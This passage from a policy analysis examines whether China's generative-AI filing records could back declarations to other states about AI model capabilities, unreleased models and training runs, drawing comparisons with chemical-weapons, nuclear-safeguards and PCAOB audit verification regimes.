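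| A named model underwent cyber or biological tests, with these results | None in the filing; some institutes and companies have results | CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory or the developer | CAICT's published grades date from July 2025 |
| Developers have reported every model above a given capability to the state | None; filings cover only some of the models | The CAC for filed services, developers for the rest | No reporting date exists |
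| No training run above a given size is under way | None; training logs and data-centre records would help | Developers and data-centre operators | Useful only if days or weeks old |

### Filing and content tests

The CAC could confirm a filing immediately. This would add little for most services, because anyone can look up the number, but the public lists have gaps and delays. Shanghai announced 11 services in August 2026 without naming them. A service that completed filing on 1 September 2026 may have had to wait 80 days, until 20 November, to appear in a national notice. Local announcements sometimes come sooner, and 第一财经 carried several from Shanghai and Beijing between June and September.

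However, a confirmation might concern the wrong product. A company has to file only what it offers to the public in China. Its app for users in Brazil or Germany may have different filters, different hidden instructions or a different model, and the Chinese file would not cover any of these. China would therefore have to identify the Chinese service in its declaration and say whether the foreign one uses the same model.

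A declaration about content tests would need more care. The CAC has the company's scores, and the national standard is public, so China could declare that a company reported at least 90% acceptable answers in a test of 1,000 questions, but this would be an official statement about a company's claim. China could declare that officials had confirmed the result only if the CAC had records of its own tests, including the number of questions, the accounts used and the score. No published account shows whether the CAC keeps such records, or keeps them in the same form in every province.

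It would also have to name the document the company tested against. The standard took effect in November 2025, but at least 439 of the 1,245 services on file in October 2026, about a third, had completed filing by June 2025. The companies behind those services would have tested against earlier documents, and the first of them filed before TC260-003 existed.

The English version should call this a "content assessment", because foreign readers could take "safety assessment" to cover weapons and cyberattacks.

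### Cyber and biological results

The filing procedure does not require the tests that this declaration would report, so the Chinese government would have to get results from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, from a developer such as DeepSeek, or from CAICT, which presumably knows the names behind its anonymous grades.

None of these results is ready to use as a declaration. CAICT's grades don't separate a model's ability from its refusals, and DeepSeek may have used different tests from everyone else. The 2025 results cover models that their developers have since replaced. The American government has its own cyber results for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which are more detailed than anything the filing standard requires.

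A useful declaration would give the model's exact version, the date, the tests, the score and the conditions. The conditions would have to include whether testers had removed the model's refusals, how many attempts they allowed and which tools the model could use. For biology, testers could reasonably give only a summary, because a detailed account of what the model got right might help someone cause harm.

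### Models reported to the state

"Developers have reported every model above this level" is a different kind of claim, because a single unreported model would make it false. To support this claim, the government needs a reporting requirement, an agreed measure of capability and a way to find developers who don't report.

The filing system provides none of these, because it lists public services rather than models. The papers also contain no capability score, so the CAC could not sort its existing files to find the strongest models.

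The Ministry of Commerce may have learned more about some unreleased models in its July 2026 talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, but there is no public sign that the companies gave it a full list.

China could make a narrower statement much sooner. The government could ask the nine leading developers whose releases SemiAnalysis reviewed to sign a list of every model they hold above an agreed score, released or not. It could then declare that these nine companies had reported their models as of a given date. The declaration would leave out universities, start-ups, the armed forces and anyone who lied, but it would cover many of the models that worry foreign governments, and officials could prepare it in weeks.

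### Training runs

A declaration that no large training run is under way depends on records about computing, which the filing procedure hardly touches.

The CAC could roughly estimate the computation used to train a model, but only after the training run had ended and only if the filing papers gave the number of parameters and training tokens (words or parts of words). Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. A model with 500 billion parameters that uses all of them on every token would therefore take about 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train on 20 trillion tokens. The estimate would leave out failed runs, experiments and much of the later training.

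Training runs in progress are harder to declare because the records go out of date quickly. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations and each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, a cluster of 10,000 chips would need about 290 days to reach it, but one with 100,000 chips would need only 29. An inventory every three months could miss the shorter run entirely. A developer might also split the work among several data centres, each handling a share below the limit.

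The declaration would have to specify whose runs it covers. Chinese companies have rented computing power in data centres abroad, which the US government moved to restrict in November 2026, as AsiaOne reports. Declaring "no run in China" would leave out runs in those data centres, and although "no run by a Chinese company" would include them, the logs would be in another country. The declaration would also have to say whether it covered the military, on which the CAC probably has no files.

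### A declaration taken apart

Suppose an invented company, Lanhai, offers the Chinese public a chatbot called Heron, which runs on its model Heron-3. The government drafts seven sentences to reassure another state.

| Draft sentence | Could the files support it? | What is missing or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Lanhai completed the filing of Heron on 12 March 2026." | Yes | Nothing, as long as "Heron" means the Chinese service |
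| "Heron met the content requirements of GB/T 45654-2025." | Partly | The files show that Lanhai reported this |
| "Chinese authorities tested Heron and found it safe." | Partly | Officials accepted its answers, which mostly concerned content |
| "Users now receive the same model that the authorities tested." | No | A record of the exact version, then and now |
| "Heron-3 cannot give serious help with cyberattacks or biological weapons." | No | Any capability test, and no test could fully justify "cannot" |
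| "Lanhai holds no more capable model." | No | A list of Lanhai's unreleased models |
| "Lanhai is not training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations." | No | Current training and computing records |

Only the sentence about filing can stay the same. An official using only the files could write: "Lanhai completed the filing of its Chinese chatbot Heron on 12 March 2026. The company reported that the model met the content requirements of the national standard, and officials questioned the service through test accounts before accepting the filing. The procedure did not require tests of cyber or biological capabilities. The CAC has received no report of a change to the filed information since the filing was completed."

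The last of these statements, "The CAC has received no report of a change", is easy to misread as saying that Lanhai never updated the model. It would also be true if Lanhai had updated the model every month and told nobody. Unreported updates are quite plausible, since only one change was reported across all filed services in September and October 2026. An honest drafter would either explain this or leave the statement out.

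The sentence about weapons would need the most rewriting even if China introduced capability tests. A supportable version might read, "On 2 March 2026, testers with access to the weights gave Heron-3 these 50 tasks, and it completed 4." Readers would then have to decide whether that result was reassuring.

### The smallest changes that would help

Several of the gaps are fairly easy to close. The table lists the changes roughly in order of difficulty, with a judgment on whether the CAC could require each one now.

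| Change | What China could then declare | Possible under present rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Officials record each official test in a standard form | What they tested, when, and with what result | Yes, the CAC can change its own practice |
| Companies file a digital fingerprint of the weights and report each new one | Which version officials tested, and which version the company says it uses now | Probably |
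| Companies identify the model behind any foreign version of a filed service | Whether a filing is relevant to users abroad | Perhaps, where the same model is involved |
| Companies file cyber and biological test results | How a filed model performed on a given date | Probably, for public services |
| Developers report strong unreleased models, and sign a statement if they have none | That developers covered by the duty have reported | Only by request; a duty needs new rules |
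| Developers and data centres report large training runs | That no reported run exceeds the limit | No |

A fingerprint here would be a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the file of weights. Changing a single parameter produces a different string. Lanhai could calculate the hash quickly and put it on the filing form. If the model had open weights, a foreign government could hash its own download and compare the result with the filed hash, although a compressed copy would not match. If the model were closed, the hash would be an unverified claim by Lanhai until officials checked the computers that run the service.

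The CAC has a good argument for requiring providers to file a hash of their model's weights now. Providers already have to report changes to their filed information within ten working days, so once the hash was part of the file, they would have to report replacing the weights. The CAC would probably want to exempt small updates, because companies that adjust their models every week would otherwise send it too many reports.

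When officials inspect a service offered to the public, Article 19 of the Interim Measures requires the provider to explain the source, size and type of its training data and how its algorithms work, and to give necessary technical and data support. The CAC could rely on this to ask for the training records behind a filed model. If TC260 wrote a standard on which tests to run, the CAC could also reasonably argue that Articles 17 and 19 together let it ask for capability results.

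These powers are much weaker when no public service is involved. Because Article 2 exempts models that a developer keeps in-house, the CAC could hardly use the same Measures to demand a list of them. It could request one, and a large developer that needs the regulator's goodwill might well comply. To make disclosure mandatory, the agencies would have to amend the Measures or issue new ones. Penalties would be easier to defend if the requirement rested on a State Council regulation or the planned AI law. The requirement would also have to cover published model weights, since a developer can release a model without offering a service.

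Requiring reports of training runs would need the most new law. The law would apply to data-centre operators as well as AI companies, set the size above which runs must be reported, and require reports before a run begins and while it continues. China could require its own companies to report runs on computing rented abroad, but it would need the other country's help to check those reports with the data centre.

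China might also need a rule on what it may share with other states. Article 19 requires officials who take part in assessments and inspections to keep trade secrets and state secrets confidential. Filing numbers are already public, but hashes, capability scores and lists of unreleased models are not. The simplest solution would be to have companies consent, when they file, to the disclosure of a few named items to other governments. Without that consent or a new legal basis, the CAC could be unable to include good evidence from its files in a declaration.

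## Whether other states could rely on such declarations

Another government could probably trust China's statement that a company had completed a filing, since China would gain little by lying and most filing numbers are public. It would have much less reason to trust a statement about what a model can do, or about models that nobody outside the company has seen. Governments accept each other's records on chemicals, nuclear material and company audits largely because outsiders can check some of them. No such arrangement exists yet for AI, though anyone with enough computing power can test a model whose weights are public.

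### The case for reliance

The CAC already has a file on most of the companies whose chatbots are open to the Chinese public. Each file contains the company's account of its data and tests and names an employee responsible for the algorithm. Most governments would need years to collect this information. The US government would find it hard to make an equivalent statement about American developers, because the pre-release testing scheme the president ordered in June 2026 is voluntary. Hogue-Spears notes that the order does not authorise licensing or preclearance.

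Beijing can also hold companies to promises it makes on their behalf. In April 2026, according to Hogue-Spears, the state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its roughly $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI agent start-up, after the deal had closed. A government with that power can presumably also stop a company from releasing a model. According to a mid-2026 ChinaTalk podcast, Beijing has informal control too, and a Chinese lab that released a frontier model without warning the authorities would be showing "very bold and self-destructive behavior".

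Companies have reasons to tell the CAC the truth. Under Article 33 of the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, the CAC can cancel a filing that a company obtained with false material and, in serious cases, fine the company 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. For a large developer, cancellation would be a much heavier penalty than the fine.

The Chinese government has its own reasons to care about accuracy. Criminals with a dangerous Chinese model could attack Chinese hospitals and banks as easily as foreign ones, so officials need to know what the model can do. And if a declaration turned out to be false, China would find it harder to lead the international AI bodies it is promoting.

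Beijing's power over AI companies supports its promises about their conduct better than its reports about their models. For example, it could enforce a promise that a company would not launch its next model before June. But if it declared that the model couldn't write working malware, its power over the company would be no substitute for testing the model.

### The case against reliance

A foreign official who receives a declaration based on the CAC's files can look up only basic details, such as the names of the company and the service, the filing number, and the algorithm's type and main purpose. The self-assessment and the test results are confidential. Pi and colleagues compare this with a British register of algorithms used by public bodies, which anyone can read but nobody verifies. In 2022, two police forces registered a tool for assessing the risk of domestic abuse and promised to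 add an impact assessment before using it. By 2025 the entry still had none, and outsiders could see that. A similar gap in a Chinese file might stay hidden for years, although Chinese officials have far more power to make the company fill it.

The content of the files could also make a declaration misleading, even one made in good faith. Officials built their tests around political content, so an honest official could vouch for a service that nobody had tested for anything a foreign government fears.

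The government would be vouching for companies it also promotes. Shenzhen offers a subsidy of up to 1 million yuan per registered algorithm, ten times the largest fine under Article 33. This doesn't show that anyone has lied to get the money. The subsidy is paid for registration rather than for a good test result, and it is too small to sway a company like Tencent. But local officials are the first to read a model filing, and a city that pays for registrations has little reason to look for bad ones.

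Singer and colleagues judged in June 2025 that the national leadership's immediate priority was AI innovation for economic growth. They also found that CnAISDA, the Chinese AI safety association, mainly served to represent China abroad, and that its exact relationship to the government was unclear. CnAISDA could therefore present a declaration to foreigners, but it would have to rely on tests done by others.

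A government isn't disqualified from vouching for its companies just because it promotes them. CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which also wants American AI to sell. But an American company, journalist or member of Congress can publicly accuse CAISI of a mistake. A Chinese employee who knew that a declaration was false would take a serious personal risk by saying so, especially if the evidence was a state secret.

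Beijing would be most tempted to mislead other states about the most important models. If the Chinese military were interested in an unreleased model with strong hacking abilities, Beijing might prefer not to disclose it. A declaration that covered only "reported" models could omit it and still be literally true.

### Legal limits on sharing the files

Article 36 of the Data Security Law is the best-known obstacle. It forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign "justice or law enforcement institutions" without official approval (DigiChina's English text, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2021). Chinese authorities handle these institutions' requests for data, under treaties or on the basis of equality and reciprocity.

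The prohibition applies to companies, so the government could still make a declaration, but the prohibition could prevent another state from checking it. If a foreign institute asked Lanhai for the test logs behind a declaration, Lanhai might need permission to provide them. A company that hands over data without the approval Article 36 requires risks a fine of up to 1 million yuan. If the consequences are serious, it risks a fine of up to 5 million yuan and the loss of its business licence.

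It is unclear whether an AI testing institute counts as a law enforcement body under Article 36. Global Law Office (2021), a Chinese law firm, thought that a literal reading could cover any part of the American executive branch. That would include CAISI, even though it only tests models. The law also doesn't say whose approval a company needs, as Gibson Dunn (2021) pointed out. A cautious company would probably wait for instructions from Beijing.

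Article 38 of the same law requires officials to keep commercial secrets confidential and not to provide them to others illegally. A filing contains many such secrets, including data sources and labelling rules. The word "illegally" leaves room for a treaty or regulation that allows officials to share certain items.

State secrets law is stricter, but it doesn't automatically cover the files. Under Article 2 of the text in force since May 2024 (NPC Observer, *Law on Guarding State Secrets*, 2024, in Chinese), a matter becomes a state secret only through a legal procedure. Article 13 includes science and technology, economic development and foreign affairs among the possible subjects, so an agency could probably find grounds to classify a capability test.

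Article 36 of the secrets law, which requires agencies to protect data that become state secrets when combined, may matter even more for AI declarations. One chatbot's score might be harmless, but a table of the strongest unreleased models in China, with their scores and the location of their chips, could easily be secret, and it is roughly what a foreign government would most want.

The 2024 revision also added "work secrets", as Atlas News' *China passes revised keeping state secrets law* (2024) reported. These are matters that an agency produces or obtains in its work that are not state secrets but would do some harm if released. The CAC's questions and its notes on a company's failed attempts would fit this description well.

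### What Beijing could waive

Beijing could lift nearly all of these limits without asking the legislature.

| Limit | What it blocks | Who could lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Data Security Law, Article 36 | A company's direct answers to some foreign agencies | The "competent authorities", which the law does not name |
| Data Security Law, Article 38 | Disclosure of a company's commercial secrets by officials | The company, by consent, or a rule that authorises disclosure |
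| Data Security Law, Articles 25 and 31 | Export of controlled or "important" data | The agencies that write and apply the export rules |
| State Secrets Law, Articles 24 and 37 | Release of classified results | The agency that classified them, or its superior |
| State Secrets Law, Article 64 | Release of work secrets | Probably the agency that holds them |

Declassification can be simple. Under Article 20 of the State Secrets Law, when an agency formally publishes something it kept secret while working on it, the information is no longer secret. Under Article 24, agencies must declassify matters early when disclosure would no longer do harm. The 2010 version of the law also let agencies share information that was still secret with foreigners, given official approval and a confidentiality agreement. The current Article 37 refers instead to "relevant state provisions", which gives the government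 more freedom and makes the procedure less clear to outsiders.

China has already loosened its secrecy rules to satisfy a foreign regulator. Its older rules required Chinese regulators to lead on-site inspections of Chinese companies listed abroad. In April 2022, the securities regulator proposed dropping this requirement, according to Reuters' *China to change confidentiality rules involving companies' offshore listings*. At the time, about 270 companies faced removal from American stock exchanges. The state secrets agency was one of the four bodies responsible for the final revision, which took effect on 31 March 2023, according to Xinhua's *China revises regulation on secret protection, archive management in overseas listing* (2023).

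Chinese law is a weak justification for refusing all access. A foreign government should worry more about how easily Beijing could withdraw a waiver. An agreement would be more useful if it approved access to specified records in advance, so that no one had to seek permission each time a result looked embarrassing.

### Chemical plants and inspectors

China has been a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention since the treaty took effect in April 1997. Its domestic system for implementing the treaty looks a lot like the AI filing system. Under 1995 regulations on controlled chemicals, companies report what they make and use, and officials may inspect them. The government uses these reports to prepare its declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The ministry in charge, MIIT, both promotes and regulates industry.

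Inspectors use the national file to decide where to go. China has thousands of chemical plants, and the OPCW could hardly work out from abroad which handle chemicals that could become weapons. The convention sorts chemicals into schedules by risk. Under its Verification Annex, a state must declare any plant that handles more than 1 tonne a year of most Schedule 2 chemicals, and a plant that handles more than 10 tonnes is open to inspection.

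Inspectors then check whether the declaration matches the plant. They can compare records with equipment and take samples to look for undeclared chemicals. They have to give only 48 hours' notice for a Schedule 2 site, which is too short to rebuild a production line. Other governments can accept MIIT's double role because they don't have to rely on its account of what happens inside the plant.

Undeclared plants are harder to check than declared ones. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, but no state did so in the convention's first 25 years. The threat of inspection may deter cheating, but it has never confirmed that a country's list of plants was complete.

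An AI version would be weaker in one respect, because a company could copy a model's weights to another data centre and delete the original in an afternoon, whereas a chemical plant would still be in place after 48 hours.

### Nuclear accounts

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) relies on national accounts even more heavily. Under its model safeguards agreement of 1972, each state keeps a record of its nuclear material, and the agency verifies the record with measurements of its own. The basic sum is simple:

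material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg, ships 100 kg and measures 517 kg at the end, 3 kg are missing. Inspectors have to decide whether measurement error could explain the gap. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as enough to make a bomb.

Under nuclear safeguards, the state supplies figures that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could never gather alone. Inspectors add seals, cameras and samples, which can expose a false declaration. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. The IAEA's samples indicated several operations, so the declaration could not be right.

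After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a secret Iraqi nuclear weapons programme, much of it at sites Iraq had never declared. The IAEA's earlier checks of declared material had not revealed the programme. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places in the states that accept it. Any declaration that "all" models are on file has a similar weakness, because checking the listed models reveals little about any that were left out.

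China has never accepted the full version of the IAEA's checks. As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, it has a voluntary agreement under which it lists certain civilian facilities and the IAEA chooses which of them to inspect. If Beijing ever opened its AI files, it might well offer a similar list of civilian models for foreigners to choose from.

Nuclear material accounting also depends on the fact that plutonium that leaves one building must be somewhere else. This doesn't work for models, because copying one leaves the original in place. Computing time is better suited to this kind of accounting. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and its logs should add up to that figure, but companies don't file those logs with the CAC.

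### Access to audit papers

The audit dispute is the closest match, because it was about whether the United States should rely on Chinese regulators. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the accounting firms that audit companies listed in the US. China obstructed its inspections in China for more than a decade. According to *柳暗花明* (2022), by 薛, 吴 and colleagues, lawyers at Han Kun, the Americans wanted to inspect the firms themselves, alone or jointly, while China wanted them to rely entirely on Chinese supervision. A 2013 memorandum gave the Americans some audit papers, provided these contained no state secrets.

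Congress changed the negotiations in 2020 by passing a law that would remove companies from American exchanges if the PCAOB could not inspect their auditors for three years in a row. By 22 August 2022, 159 companies were on the official list of affected companies. The two sides signed an agreement four days later.

The Chinese and American accounts of the 2022 audit agreement differ. In the Chinese account, the Americans would get audit papers through Chinese regulators and interview staff with Chinese officials taking part. According to PCAOB's *China Agreement* (2022), the board alone would choose what to inspect, see complete papers and have direct access to staff. 薛 and colleagues also report a compromise under which inspectors would view sensitive material, such as personal data, through a special procedure but could keep what they needed to support their findings. Both accounts can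 be true, since papers may go through Chinese regulators and still arrive complete.

The PCAOB then tested whether they did. According to PCAOB (2022), more than 30 staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong inspecting two firms and eight audits. They chose five audits at first and added three later, deliberately including kinds that China had previously withheld, such as those of large state-owned companies. Chinese officials delivered all the documents on time and without deletions, and arranged for witnesses to appear.

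The PCAOB reported in May 2023 that its inspectors had found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits. In each of the seven, the audit firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its work. This doesn't mean that seven companies had published false accounts, and the board said that first inspections in other countries had produced similar results. But the audit papers had existed all along, and American investors learned of the problems only after outside inspectors read them.

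The same method would work for the CAC's files. Suppose a tenth of them contained a serious falsehood, and inspectors always recognised one when they read it. Inspectors who read eight files chosen at random would find at least one falsehood 57% of the time, and those who read 29 would do so 95% of the time. Foreign inspectors wouldn't need to read all 1,245 filings, but they would have to choose the sample themselves.

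The agreement has lasted, with some friction. In February 2026 the head of the US securities regulator said new PCAOB members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement, according to Roland (2026), in *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance on audit*. The PCAOB's chairman watched inspections in Shanghai that October and met senior Chinese regulators in Beijing. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) describes the trip as the first visit to mainland China by a head of the board. The American side insisted it would not lower its standards for inspections in China, according to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026).

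Foreign governments have less leverage over AI than the United States had over Chinese companies listed on its stock exchanges. The United States could threaten to delist those companies, and China wanted them to stay. A government could keep an uninspected Chinese chatbot out of its market or refuse to buy it, but it could do little about model weights that people had already downloaded.

### Checking released weights

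A foreign government can test an open-weight model without relying on the Chinese filing. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated only 22 days after Z.ai released the model. CAISI ran the downloaded weights itself, so neither Z.ai nor the CAC could give it a version made more cautious for the test.

CAISI also checked its own setup by reproducing Z.ai's published results on two benchmarks. It ran a compressed version of the model because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its users. For mathematics, it used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. A Chinese declaration would therefore have to include the prompt and settings, or other states could mistake a difference in method for a false claim.

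Some differences would be too large to attribute to chance. Suppose China declared that a released model had completed 4 of 50 hacking tasks. If the model's true success rate was 8%, a foreign tester repeating the test would see six or more successes about one time in five, so that result would prove nothing. The tester would see 15 or more successes less than once in 100,000 tests. After such a result, the foreign government could reasonably ask whether the Chinese testers had used a different version or left the model's refusals in place.

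Such checks cover only part of a declaration, because they leave out the training data and the filters on the Chinese chatbot. They also require powerful hardware. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, used some of Nvidia's most advanced chips. A smaller country might have to trust CAISI instead of the CAC, China's internet regulator, and some governments would not like that any better.

Accurate declarations about released models would build some confidence in Beijing's other statements, but a government that planned to deceive would be careful to tell the truth wherever others could check it. Ten accurate reports on downloadable models would be good evidence that Chinese testers were competent, but much weaker evidence that no stronger model was being kept on a private server.

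This kind of checking may also become rarer. The ChinaTalk podcast discussed a Reuters report that the commerce ministry and the state planning agency were weighing export controls on model weights. The founders of MiniMax and Zhipu had meanwhile publicly recommitted to open releases. If China restricted its strongest models, foreign governments would lose their best independent check just as those models became more dangerous.

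### Chinese views on verification

No Chinese official appears to have said publicly how another state could verify a declaration about an AI model, and no researcher seems to have proposed using the CAC's filings for this purpose. Pi and colleagues describe the filing system as infrastructure to which regulators can keep adding duties, and Hogue-Spears suggests adding capability tests, but both have domestic regulation in mind.

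Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, written in May 2026 by a participant in unofficial U.S.-China talks, reports that Chinese experts fear joint tests could become a way to spy on Chinese AI companies and sensitive government data. Deep inspection of weights, code and training data would probably be unacceptable. The article adds that promises based only on black-box access might be hard to verify or enforce.

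That leaves fairly few options. Foreign testers could run agreed tests on the company's own machines without taking a copy of the model, much as the PCAOB's inspectors viewed some sensitive papers under special rules. Inspectors from an international body might worry Beijing less than Americans would, and the OPCW already sends inspectors to Chinese chemical plants. Geopolitechs reports that some American experts want to cooperate on testing and standards without sharing core models. Such cooperation would be easier to agree on, but comparing methods wouldn't verify anything about a particular model.

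Chinese experts also doubt American promises. According to Geopolitechs, many fear that Congress or a later president could abandon an agreement after China had made real concessions, or use China's disclosures against it as evidence. China insisted on reciprocity in the audit agreement, at least on paper, and would presumably do so again. Washington would then have to decide whether to let Chinese inspectors query an unreleased American model, and it might find that request as alarming as Beijing finds the American one.
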